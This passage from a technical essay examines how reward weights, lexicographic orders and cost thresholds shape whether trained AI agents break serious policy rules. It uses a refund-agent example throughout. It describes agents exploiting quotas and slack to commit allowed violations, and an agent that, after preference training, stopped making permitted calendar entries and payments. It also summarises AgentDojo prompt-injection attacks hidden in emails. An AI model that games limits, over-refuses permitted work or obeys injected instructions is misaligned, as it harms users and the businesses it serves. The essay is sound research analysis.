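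$$p = \frac{0.04}{0.80 - v}$$

This risk shrinks as *v* falls, to 0.004% at *v* = −1,000, but no finite *v* makes it zero.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, a list of numbers compared lexicographically can still represent them. The theorem does not specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough under an axiom they call Safety First, which supposes one infinitely bad outcome $o^\dagger$. For any safe gambles *p* and *q* and any probability ε above zero,

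$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q$$

so even the best safe gamble, once mixed with any chance of disaster, is worse than the worst safe one. This breaks continuity. When *p* is better than *q*, the mixture is worse than *q* at every ε above zero and better than *q* at ε = 0, and at no point are the two equally good. The agent then needs two quantities to make a decision, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when the other direction is safer, and pursues the reward when both directions are equally safe.

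Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result for reinforcement learning. They study rewards that assign one number to each state and action, regardless of what happened earlier. Such a reward can rank all policies the same way as a rule that combines several objectives only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. A lexicographic order is not equivalent to one, except in trivial cases, such as when the objectives all rank policies identically.

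Skalse and Abate's result does not rule out a single-number reward when the designer wants only one particular policy to come out best and that policy always takes the same action in a given state. Some single-number reward will then work, as a weight of 25 did for the kettle customer when the outcomes were certain. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on complex tasks seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed policies it does find.

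### When finite weights are enough

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets the effect of a priority order from a weighted sum. The agent's objectives, from first to last, are to wait for a human's approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The task reward is capped, and the weights are far enough apart that lower objectives cannot outweigh the ones the proof covers. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for the human and never lies. The agent fully controls whether it waits, so it never has to trade a small chance of not waiting for more task reward. If the agent learns the objectives imperfectly, the probability of failure stays below a limit that rises with the size of the errors.

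For the refund agent, the serious rule needs a weight above 20 when outcomes are certain, and a higher one when actions only risk breaking the rule. If the smallest difference between any two unequal risks is δ, the weight must exceed 20/δ, which is 2,000 when δ is one percentage point. But if the agent can choose at random between two actions, it can make the difference arbitrarily small, and then no weight is enough.

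*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) turns a priority order into a single reward. This seems to contradict these results, but the reward is minus infinity for any action ruled out by a higher objective. The paper also treats every action within a set distance of the best as equally acceptable under that objective, and calls these actions its "action indifference space". The agent then chooses among the remaining actions according to the lowest objective.

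### How an agent learns a priority order

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms. The first learns a separate table of values for each objective, which predicts how much of that objective will follow from each action. To choose an action, the agent finds the best value on the first objective and discards every action that falls more than a small slack τ below it. It repeats this for each lower objective in turn, considering only the actions that are left, and picks at random from the final set. Occasionally it tries a random action from the full set instead, so that it keeps learning about the others. When it updates its prediction for a lower objective, it assumes that its later actions will also respect the higher-priority objectives.

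Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds the lexicographically best policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying all of them, and τ is above zero but smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' true values. The designer usually cannot know that gap in advance. For any τ, they prove a weaker guarantee: the eventual loss on the first objective is at most

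$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the first objective is to minimise unverified refunds, τ is 0.01 refunds and γ is 0.99. The limit is then one whole refund. Slack applies to every decision, so a small amount can add up over a long task.

The second family of algorithms adjusts a policy's parameters directly, as GRPO does. It improves the first objective, then improves the second while keeping the first within τ of the level it reached, and treats further objectives the same way. The algorithm can work on all the objectives at the same time because it learns faster on the higher ones. Each update is a weighted sum of the objectives, but the weights change during training, and a higher objective gains weight when its level drops. These algorithms reach a policy that is lexicographically best, or nearly so, at least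 among similar policies.

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their lexicographic algorithms, which had to minimise harm first and maximise reward second, with three methods that limit harm to a set level. They ran each one ten times in three simulated environments.

- In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region. All the lexicographic agents became fairly safe, and so did two of the three constrained ones. The value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward among the safe agents. The two policy-based ones reduced harm more aggressively and earned less.
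- In GridNav, the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and a random push moves it off course 10% of the time. The value-based agent was the safest of all and earned no reward. The policy-based ones were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more.
- In Intersection, the agent drives through heavy traffic. Every method caused about as much harm as random driving, yet all of them increased their reward.

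Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, since an agent that cannot improve the first objective still improves the second. This is useful if the first objective is speed, but a refund agent that had not learned to verify customers would still get better at paying them. The algorithms also guarantee safety only in the policy they finally reach, not during training.

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) directly compared a strict priority order with weighted sums for steering an already trained robot navigation model, whose rules included staying off lawns. Out of 60 episodes per repeat, the priority order succeeded in 56.0 on average and the weighted sums in 49.7 to 51.0. The robot crossed 2.60 metres of lawn per episode under the order and 6.34 to 6.84 under the sums, but it drove about 9 metres further per episode under the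 order. When the researchers applied the order only to the paths the model had already proposed, the robot still crossed 7.01 metres of lawn, down from 9.24. Used this way, the order can only choose among the proposed paths, so it can do little if none of them is good.

### Too little slack and too much

An agent has to estimate its violation rate from experience, and two estimates rarely tie, even when the true rates are equal. Suppose the refund agent has two ways of handling customers, each with a true violation rate of 0.5%. One passes all 20 procedural checks and the other passes ten. After 1,000 attempts at each, the two violation counts match only about 13% of the time. With no slack, the procedural checks affect the choice only when the counts match, so in about 44% of such comparisons the agent picks the method that passes ten checks because it happened to have fewer violations.

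More data helps, but serious violations are rare, so it takes many attempts to measure a difference in how often they occur. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains an agent on recorded data, for safety first and performance second. Its bound on safety violations also depends on the amount of data and on how well the data cover the behaviour the agent learns.

Allowing slack removes the noise problem but creates another. If the shop treats violation rates within one percentage point as a tie, the agent will prepare the draft even at a 0.9% risk of a violation, because the draft passes one more check. Over 1,000 such customers, it makes about nine unverified refunds in return for 1,000 procedural passes. It would accept the same nine refunds for a single extra pass in total, because violations within the slack don't count against it. A weighted sum would at least subtract something for each violation. Optimizing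 the lower-priority objective will tend to use up all the slack that raises its score.

The slack therefore sets how far the violation rate may rise above the lowest rate the agent can achieve. Some lexicographic methods use a fixed limit instead. In *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Giuseppi and Pietrabissa, 2020), a higher-priority objective stops counting once it meets its limit, which makes the method close to a cost threshold.

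### Priority orders for language models

A search for language-model agents trained under a strict order over a written operating policy found only approximations. The closest in method is a change to GRPO by Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. They compute a separate advantage for a primary and an auxiliary objective. When the two have the same sign, they add them. When the signs conflict, they shrink the primary advantage without letting it change sign:

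$$A = A_{pri}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{aux}|}{|A_{pri}|}\right)\right]$$

Here α is the weight of the auxiliary objective, and the formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two of four attempts refuse to pay the kettle customer and two pay. The refusals have an advantage of +1 on the serious rule and −1 on procedure, and the payments have the reverse. With equal weights, the advantages add up to zero for all four attempts, so the agent learns nothing. The new formula gives +0.24 for refusing and −0.24 for paying, and a final rescaling turns these into +1 and −1. But if all four attempts pay, the advantages on the serious rule are all zero. The result then depends only on procedure, so training reinforces whichever forbidden payment followed procedure best.

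Yuan and colleagues tested the method on tasks where the agent must decide whether to call a tool. The primary objective was to answer correctly, and the auxiliary one was to make few calls. Accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 87.7% for GRPO with added rewards, and both agents averaged 0.33 calls per question. A method that gives no credit for making few calls when the answer is wrong reached 86.9%. These gains are modest, and neither objective was a rule about harm.

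In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) put avoiding harm first. They train an agent to talk with a simulated dementia patient, and a second model flags conversations with serious failures, such as endorsing something unsafe. A flagged conversation gets an advantage of −λ at every turn, while an unflagged one keeps its ordinary advantage. The ordinary advantage is the sum of five ranks, each between −1 and 1, so it can't fall below −5. Every unflagged conversation therefore ranks above every flagged one if λ is above 5.

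| Training | Conversations with a serious violation | Quality of care, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that sums normalised rewards | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| Baseline with the safety rule | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method without the safety rule | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| Full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The safety rule prevented most violations with little or no loss of quality. But it ranks finished conversations, not how risky an approach is. Since −λ is finite, a risky approach that usually works can still have the higher average advantage, as the draft did under a gate.

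Other methods apply the priority order outside the reward calculation. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) first train specialist models, each for one quality such as correctness or brevity. They then check each of the main model's answers against the objectives in order of priority, and the specialist for the first unmet objective corrects the answer. They remove any parts of the correction that would work against higher-ranked specialists. With four specialists and a main model of about 30 billion parameters, the main model kept about 90% of the specialists' gain in mathematics accuracy, compared with about 57% for the next best method. Jang and colleagues call their method a heuristic and do not claim that it reaches the lexicographic optimum.

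*SPA* (2025) ranks harmlessness above helpfulness and trains on pairs of answers where one answer is better on both. A model can't learn from these pairs which answer to prefer in the kettle case, where refusing is better on the serious rule but worse on procedure.

A reward labeled "lexicographic" may also fail to enforce a strict priority order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a reward it calls lexicographic to train a model to write research ideas, which are judged on five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, it is the total number of criteria met. An idea that meets all nine criteria therefore earns 5, while one that fails two primary criteria but meets the other seven earns 7. A designer can catch an error like this by scoring a few invented cases before training.

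### An order learned from preferences

A trainer can avoid numerical scores by showing the model pairs of attempts and marking which is better. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* does this for agents with tools. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email that asks for a bank transfer. A program based on a one-page policy checks the agent's tool calls, including whether the user named the recipient of a payment.

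The agent, Qwen3-8B, first made 2,351 attempts at banking, travel and office tasks, and learned to imitate 158 that completed the task without a forbidden call. It then trained on 113 pairs of attempts with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one. In each pair, the preferred attempt completed the task within the policy, while the rejected attempt's record ended just after a forbidden call. One forbidden call was enough for rejection, so the designer never had to decide how large a penalty to give a violation.

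On new tasks, with no program blocking forbidden calls, the share of attempts with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. The paper tested whether the policy information caused the improvement by keeping the preferred attempts and changing the rejected ones.

| Rejected attempts used in training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
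|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained model | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| None, imitation only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Attempts with a forbidden call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Any failed attempts, 55% with a forbidden call | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Failed attempts without a forbidden call | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |

The trained agent committed fewer violations when a larger share of the rejected attempts contained one. The number of pairs does not explain this, because the agent did at least as well with only 73 of the 113 pairs. Where the record stopped may also matter. In a single run, stopping at a random turn left violations in 16.9% of attempts, compared with 9.2% when the record stopped at the forbidden call.

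The agent also improved in situations it had not trained on. Under a new style of attack, violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. When the agent trained only on banking and travel, its violations on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. These are strong results for so few examples, but the program that chose the training pairs also measured the violations, and the paper's author knew the benchmark's attacks when writing the travel and office policies.

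The paper defines any attempt without a violation as better than any attempt with one, even if only the violating attempt completes the task. The experiment does not test that case, because every preferred attempt in the training pairs had also completed its task. If the shop counted a refund as the only way to complete the kettle customer's task, this method would form no pair for that customer.

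The drawback appeared in travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as adding a calendar entry. In the one run for which the paper reports it, completion of these tasks fell from nine of 14 attempts (64.3%) before training to none after. Average completion of such tasks across all three areas barely changed, from 21.5% to 21.1%, because a gain on office tasks offset the loss on travel.

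Both travel tasks behind that figure needed a calendar entry, and the trained agent had stopped creating such entries, although its training attempts included 25 legitimate ones. Permitted banking payments also fell, from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. The paper concludes that an agent must see both permitted and forbidden uses of a tool to learn the boundary between them, and that even this may not be enough. Limiting how often each tool appeared in the rejected attempts raised overall completion to 43.9% but recovered none of the travel tasks. The checker also contributed by wrongly rejecting a calendar entry that the user had requested in one test task.

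A closer test suggests that the agent learned part of the boundary between forbidden and permitted calls. In 41 matched situations, its rate of forbidden calls fell from 56.1% to zero, while its rate of permitted calls rose slightly, from 19.5% to 24.4%. However, all the permitted calls were payments or emails, and the agent made no hotel bookings or calendar entries even when they were permitted. On the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the preference-trained agent was even less active. It made no changes to the database in 60 conversations, so it broke no rule about changes, and it still passed 31.7% of the conversations.

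## What happens when violations are capped by a cost threshold?

The shop could also limit how often unverified refunds happen. It would take the serious rule out of the reward and count violations separately, as a cost. The goal of training would then be to find the agent that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost at or below a threshold *d*. A manager who can't say how many missing receipts equal one such refund may still be able to say that no more than 1% of conversations should contain an unverified refund. But training doesn't penalize violations while the average stays within the limit, so the agent has a reason to commit as many as the limit allows.

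Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name is the standard reference. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving between states and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

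Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and *R* and *C* are the total reward and total cost per attempt, averaged over many attempts.

### How training finds the price

The most common solution, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit back into a price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and training adjusts it until the agent meets the limit. Formally, the method looks for a solution to

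$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d)$$

In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the checker records the reward and cost of each.
2. Training updates the agent as usual, but with *R* − λ*C* as the reward.
3. Training compares the batch's average cost, $\hat C$, with the limit and changes the multiplier to

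$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \beta(\hat C - d)\bigr)$$

where β sets the size of the change. The price rises while violations are above the limit and falls while they are below it, but never drops below zero.

*SafeDojo* (2026) builds on an earlier method called Constrained GRPO. It trains robot controllers with a cost limit because training with a fixed penalty can still favour an attempt that exceeds the limit if its reward is high enough.

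A second family of methods began in 2017 with constrained policy optimization, by Joshua Achiam and colleagues. This method restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit, which should keep the agent close to the limit throughout training, not only at the end.

### The threshold becomes a quota

Suppose the refund agent's reward is the share of the 20 procedural checks it passes, and a conversation has a cost of 1 if it contains an unverified refund. Refusing the kettle customer earns 14/20, or 0.70, with no cost, while paying the refund earns 1.00 with a cost of 1. Customers who, like this one, can't prove their identity make up 10% of the traffic. The agent handles everyone else perfectly, and the shop sets *d* at 1% of all conversations.

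If the agent pays in a share *q* of the hard cases, its average reward is 0.97 + 0.03*q* and its average cost is 0.1*q*. The reward rises with *q*, so it is highest at the largest *q* the limit allows, which is 0.1. At that value, the agent pays in one hard case in ten. Over 10,000 conversations, it makes 100 unverified refunds and gains 600 procedural passes. An agent that always refused would also meet the limit, but its average reward would be 0.970 instead of 0.973, so training pushes the agent toward paying in some hard cases.

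The multiplier follows from the same numbers. With the price included, the agent's objective is

$$0.97 + 0.03q - \lambda(0.1q - 0.01)$$

and raising *q* changes it at the rate 0.03 − 0.1λ. If λ is below 0.30, the agent does best by always paying, and if λ is above 0.30, by always refusing. Only at exactly 0.30 is it willing to do some of each, so that is where the multiplier has to settle. A price of 0.30 equals six procedural checks at 0.05 each, which is the number that paying saves. The method has found the exchange rate at which the trade breaks even, and it stays there. Lowering *d* to 0.5% would halve the number of refunds but leave the price at 0.30.

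An agent that switches immediately to whichever option is better never settles on one. Suppose β is 1 and λ starts at zero. The agent pays every hard case, the average cost is 0.10, and λ rises by 0.09 per update until it reaches 0.36. Then the agent refuses them all, the cost drops to zero, and λ falls by 0.01 per update until it is below 0.30 and the agent pays again. From then on, the agent pays them all in one update out of ten and none in the other nine, so its violation rate averages exactly 1% over training. But the shop deploys the agent from a single update, when the rate is either 0% or 10%. Real models change more gradually, but *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) warns that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or satisfy their constraints poorly.

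The quota's effect also depends on the mix of customers. If hard cases made up less than 1% of training conversations, the agent could pay all of them without reaching the limit, so the multiplier would fall to zero and the serious rule would have no effect. If a wave of fraud later raised hard cases from 10% to 30% of traffic, an agent that paid one in ten of them would go from meeting the limit to three times over it without changing its behaviour.

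The cost threshold allows the draft refund at higher risk than the gate did. The gate allowed it only when the risk of early payment was below 5%. Under the threshold, if a draft leads to early payment 10% of the time, drafting in every hard case uses exactly the allowed 1% and earns 0.75 on average in those cases, compared with 0.73 for paying one in ten and refusing the rest.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that limits on total cost treat violations as spending from a transferable budget, which is natural for fuel or total exposure to something harmful. A delivery robot that saves fuel on one trip may reasonably use it on the next. But a budget does not suit a rule against paying strangers, because refusing nine of them does not make it acceptable to pay the tenth.

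### Language models trained under a threshold

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the method to language models. They asked crowdworkers to judge separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. Their stated goal was for no answer to have a cost above zero. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead.

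Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of its answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The multiplier can't explain all of the improvement, because each round also added new preference data, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

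A comparison with fixed multipliers better isolates the effect of adjusting the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained the model on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost and tried seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Low values improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and high values did the reverse. The middle values, 1 and 2, improved both but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. The adjustable multiplier is therefore useful to a designer who doesn't know the right value in advance.

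However, the average cost can meet the limit even when some answers are unsafe. The cost model gives safe answers negative costs, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". For example, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 have an average of −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92, but only 76.74% of answers were individually within the limit.

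Their alternative counts only costs above zero, so safe answers can't earn credit.

| Training of Llama3.2-3B | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Counting only costs above zero | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The shop should likewise set each cost to either 0 or 1. If the refund agent received a cost of −0.1 for each successful identity check, ten checks on honest customers would cancel the cost of one refund to a stranger. Using only 0 and 1 prevents this, although the 1% allowance remains.

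Later work has changed other parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with a chosen level of confidence. The limit still applies to an average, so the guarantee does not remove the quota. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a cost model trained on comparisons may rate a safe answer as unsafe because it is slightly worse than another safe answer, and that its scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning. The paper trains a new cost model on direct safety labels and returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. Some work still uses the original objective, such as the language-model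 experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Pooled costs bring the trade back

A shop with many rules might prefer one limit to 21. Suppose it also counts procedural breaches toward the cost, with 5 points for a serious breach and 1 for a procedural one, and rewards the agent only for settling the customer's request. Refusing the kettle customer fails six procedural checks, for a cost of 6. Giving the forbidden refund breaks only the serious rule, for a cost of 5, so the refund has both the lower cost and the higher reward.

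Tightening the limit makes this worse. Refusing scores one point higher in cost than paying, so the advantage of paying grows by λ, and a stricter limit raises λ. If hard cases are 10% of traffic, the average cost per conversation is 0.60 if the agent always refuses and 0.50 if it always pays. If a shop set the limit at 0.55, its agent would have to pay at least half of the strangers.

Assigning a serious breach a cost above 6 fixes the individual case, as a heavier weight did in the compliance score. But the agent can still offset a breach in one conversation by reducing its cost in others. If a serious breach has a cost of 25, paying the kettle customer adds 19 more than refusing would, and the agent can offset that by avoiding 19 slips with other customers.

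Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated vehicles to follow rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A monitor issues a cost when a vehicle breaks a rule, with larger costs for more dangerous breaches. In the version they analyse mathematically, they pool the rules by comparing the weighted sum of the costs with a single limit, which is the weighted sum of the limits for each rule. A vehicle that stays well below its limit on minor rules can therefore exceed its limit on collisions and remain within the combined limit.

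The same paper also gives an update that avoids this, with a separate multiplier and limit for each rule *k*:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha(\hat C_k - d_k)\bigr)$$

where α is the step size. Under separate limits, a spotless procedural record gives the refund agent no extra room for unverified refunds. A group of rules can share a limit if the shop really is indifferent between breaking one and breaking another, which may be true of a missing receipt and a missing reason code.

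Separate limits can conflict. Suppose the shop allows unverified refunds in 1% of conversations and an average of 0.5 failed checks per conversation. Refusing every hard case produces an average of 0.6 failed checks. To reduce that to 0.5, the agent has to grant refunds in one hard case in six, which raises unverified refunds to about 1.7% of conversations. No agent can meet both limits, so both multipliers keep rising, and the agent's behaviour depends on which rises faster. Before training, the shop should check that an always-refusing agent would meet all the other limits.

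### What exactly the limit counts

"At most 1%" can mean several things. For 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of them hard cases, the limits differ as follows.

| Limit on unverified refunds | Most that it allows |
|---|---|
| An average of 0.01 per conversation | 100 refunds, even if they are all in one conversation |
| At most 1% of conversations contain one | 100 conversations, each with any number of refunds |
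| At most 1% of hard cases contain one | 10 conversations, each with any number of refunds |
| None in any conversation | No refunds |

A chance constraint limits the share of conversations with a violation. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) use one in *TraCeS* for tasks where a person can judge whether a whole attempt was acceptable but can't assign a cost to each step. Their model learns from these verdicts which steps probably caused a rejection, and training then requires a chosen share of attempts to be acceptable, 90% in their main experiments. They assume that the agent can't later undo a violation, which is true of a refund paid to a thief. But because this limit allows 10% of attempts to be unacceptable, the refund agent could still pay every hard case.

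A chance constraint, like a fixed penalty that applies only once, does not count a second unverified refund in the same conversation. A shop that cares about the number or size of these refunds needs a separate limit on them.

Setting a separate limit for hard cases allows far fewer violations, because the many ordinary conversations no longer dilute the violation rate, but the agent is still allowed to pay one stranger in a hundred. The shop must know which cases are hard to apply this limit. That is easy in a simulation, where the designer decides who can prove their identity.

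Milosevic and colleagues propose a different kind of limit, based on the probability that an attempt "survives". Each violation lowers that probability, and rewards count only in proportion to it. The constraint requires a minimum probability of survival, averaged over the length of the task. If an unverified refund reduced survival to zero, the agent would earn nothing from the refund or any later step, but would keep what it had already earned. The agent could therefore leave a risky step until last, when it has little reward left to lose. Milosevic and colleagues say that their method offers no guarantee about individual actions, and that some tasks still need a limit on total cost.

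### A threshold of zero

Setting *d* to zero removes the quota. Because the cost can't be negative, the multiplier then rises after every batch that contains a violation and never falls. Once it passes 0.30, the agent refuses the kettle customer every time.

The draft is harder to exclude. It earns 0.05 more than refusing, so if the risk of an early payment is *p*, the multiplier has to exceed 0.05/*p*, which is 5 at a risk of 1%. As with fixed weights, no finite multiplier works for every risk. The theory behind the Lagrangian method usually assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit. When the limit is zero violations, no policy can do that. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason to expect the usual theory to fail for strict constraints. They replace the multiplier with a penalty that can only increase, up to a maximum they set to keep training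 stable.

Rare violations also provide little data for updating the multiplier. If an agent makes an unverified refund in 0.1% of conversations, about 60% of 512-conversation batches will contain no such refunds.

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested constrained methods with cost limits near zero in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. With a limit of 0.5, both constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method settled at an average cost of about 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither reached zero, even after training converged. The agents stayed close to the limit, sometimes slightly above it.

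He and colleagues then tried negative limits, which no agent can meet. With constrained policy optimization, a limit of −0.1 nearly eliminated violations and −1.0 eliminated them, but the reward dropped sharply because the method then optimized only for the constraint. Negative limits made no difference with the Lagrangian method. This is a little surprising, since an impossible limit should keep raising the multiplier throughout training. They explain that the method applied roughly the same penalty at each update as it did with a limit of zero.

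Changing what counted as a cost worked better. He et al. used an evolutionary search to design an extra cost, starting with 50 candidates and repeatedly keeping and altering the best tenth. The winning cost penalized the robot for being next to a hazard as well as inside it. With this safety margin, both the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization reached zero violations on all the tested tasks with a simple robot, at some loss of reward. With a four-legged robot, only the Lagrangian method reached zero violations, and constrained policy optimization never taught the robot to do the task. A hand-designed margin three times the normal size also led to zero violations, but with much less reward.

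The shop could give the refund agent a margin too, by assigning a small cost to opening the refund form or preparing a draft before verifying the customer. These near misses are far more common than unverified refunds, so training would have more data for adjusting the multiplier. They should have their own limit, because under a shared one the agent could offset an unverified refund with fewer near misses.

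### Eleven rewards for agents on a budget

Most of this evidence comes from robots and single-answer tasks. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and the University of Oxford, reports a large comparison on language-model agents with tools. The researchers gave the agents a budget and tested which reward best taught them to finish the task within it.

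They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld, the agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps, with a budget of steps, app calls or generated tokens. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid with a budget of turns. Each trained agent handled one environment and one kind of budget, but the budget's size varied, and the agent read how much remained after every turn. Under most of the rewards, the agent could exceed its budget during training, and the result was scored afterward.

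One of the eleven rewards depended only on task success, while the other ten also took the budget into account. The second column of the table shows the reward for a successful attempt that exceeds its budget by 50%. A success earns 1 before any deduction, and a failure earns 0. The last two columns cover all eight combinations of model, environment and budget type, and count a success only if the agent stayed within budget.

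| Reward | Successful attempt, 50% over budget | Share of budgets where it had the most successes | Average gap to the best reward, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty that grows with the overspend (Linear-Mag) | 0.75 | 3.1% | 14.01 |
| Attempt stopped at the budget (Trunc) | Not possible | 6.6% | 7.56 |
| Learned price for overspending (Rate) | 0 to 1 | 3.1% | 7.46 |
| Fixed negative reward (Gate-Neg) | −1 | 16.1% | 6.00 |
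| Success decays with the overspend (Exp-Mag) | 0.37 | 7.8% | 4.32 |
| Sigmoid penalty from the start (Sigmoid) | 0.27 | 14.0% | 4.31 |
| Sigmoid penalty beyond the budget (Sigmoid-Gate) | 0.54 | 20.1% | 3.82 |
| Penalty on all spending (Linear-Cost) | 0.25 | 11.6% | 3.75 |
| Zero for any overspend (Gate) | 0 | 12.4% | 3.33 |
| Learned price plus a growing penalty (Dual) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 10.8% | 2.92 |

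The sigmoid penalty, which rises smoothly beyond the budget and levels off at 1, most often produced the highest success rate at an individual budget. The learned price with a growing penalty was closest to the best success rate on average. The simple gate did nearly as well, and it came within two points of the best at 39.8% of budgets, more often than any other reward.

Lamb and colleagues measured compliance as how often the agent finished within budget when nothing stopped it, whether or not it succeeded. Before training, the 9B model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. With a budget of 36 steps, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 19% for the 4B model. Training on task success alone improved compliance but still left it weak. The fixed negative reward generally produced the best compliance, though no reward made it perfect. Of the ten rewards, only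 the fixed negative one always ranks a failure within budget above a success over budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this ranking made agents hesitant near the limit, so they missed some successes.

Two of the rewards use a cost threshold. They allow the agent to overspend in 5% of attempts and adjust the penalty for overspending with a multiplier, as in the refund example. Lamb and colleagues capped the penalty so that a success over budget would never score below a failure within it. The agent can therefore keep breaking the limit after the penalty has reached its maximum, and Lamb and colleagues do not claim that the agents met the 5% target. The cap would be a mistake for a serious rule, because an unverified refund that pleases the customer should score below a refusal that doesn't.

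They also warn against pooling all budgets under one constraint, because an agent can then break the tight ones and make up for it on the generous ones. They therefore gave each budget its own limit and multiplier. Within one budget, the agent can still exceed the limit on hard tasks and compensate on easy ones. The refund agent's quota has the same problem, since complying with policy for easy customers leaves room for violations with hard ones.

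The ranking is tentative because most of the comparisons rest on a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training for the worst reward in the table, the three runs differed by about ten points at some budgets. The 0.41-point gap between the two best rewards could easily be due to chance, but the large gap between the best and the worst probably is not.

Resource limits resemble policy rules in that the instructions state them, breaking them can help the agent finish the task, and a program can detect every breach. The trained agents coped with budgets they had not seen and with a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, which suggests they had learned to follow the stated limit instead of memorising a few numbers.

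But a budget is more forgiving than a rule against unverified refunds. Going one step over is nearly harmless, so it makes sense for the penalty to grow with the overrun, whereas the first unverified refund may already be the whole loss. The agent also sees its remaining budget after each turn, but it gets no similar warning before it pays a stranger. And each agent in the study had only one limit. Under tight step budgets, agents trained with three of the better rewards learned to make about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about one for agents trained on success alone. This was a sensible way to save steps, and the instructions recommended it. But the refund agent's policy has a procedural check against making more than one tool call at a time, so the same habit would have kept that agent within budget while breaking another rule.

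## How does the training algorithm alter the weights?

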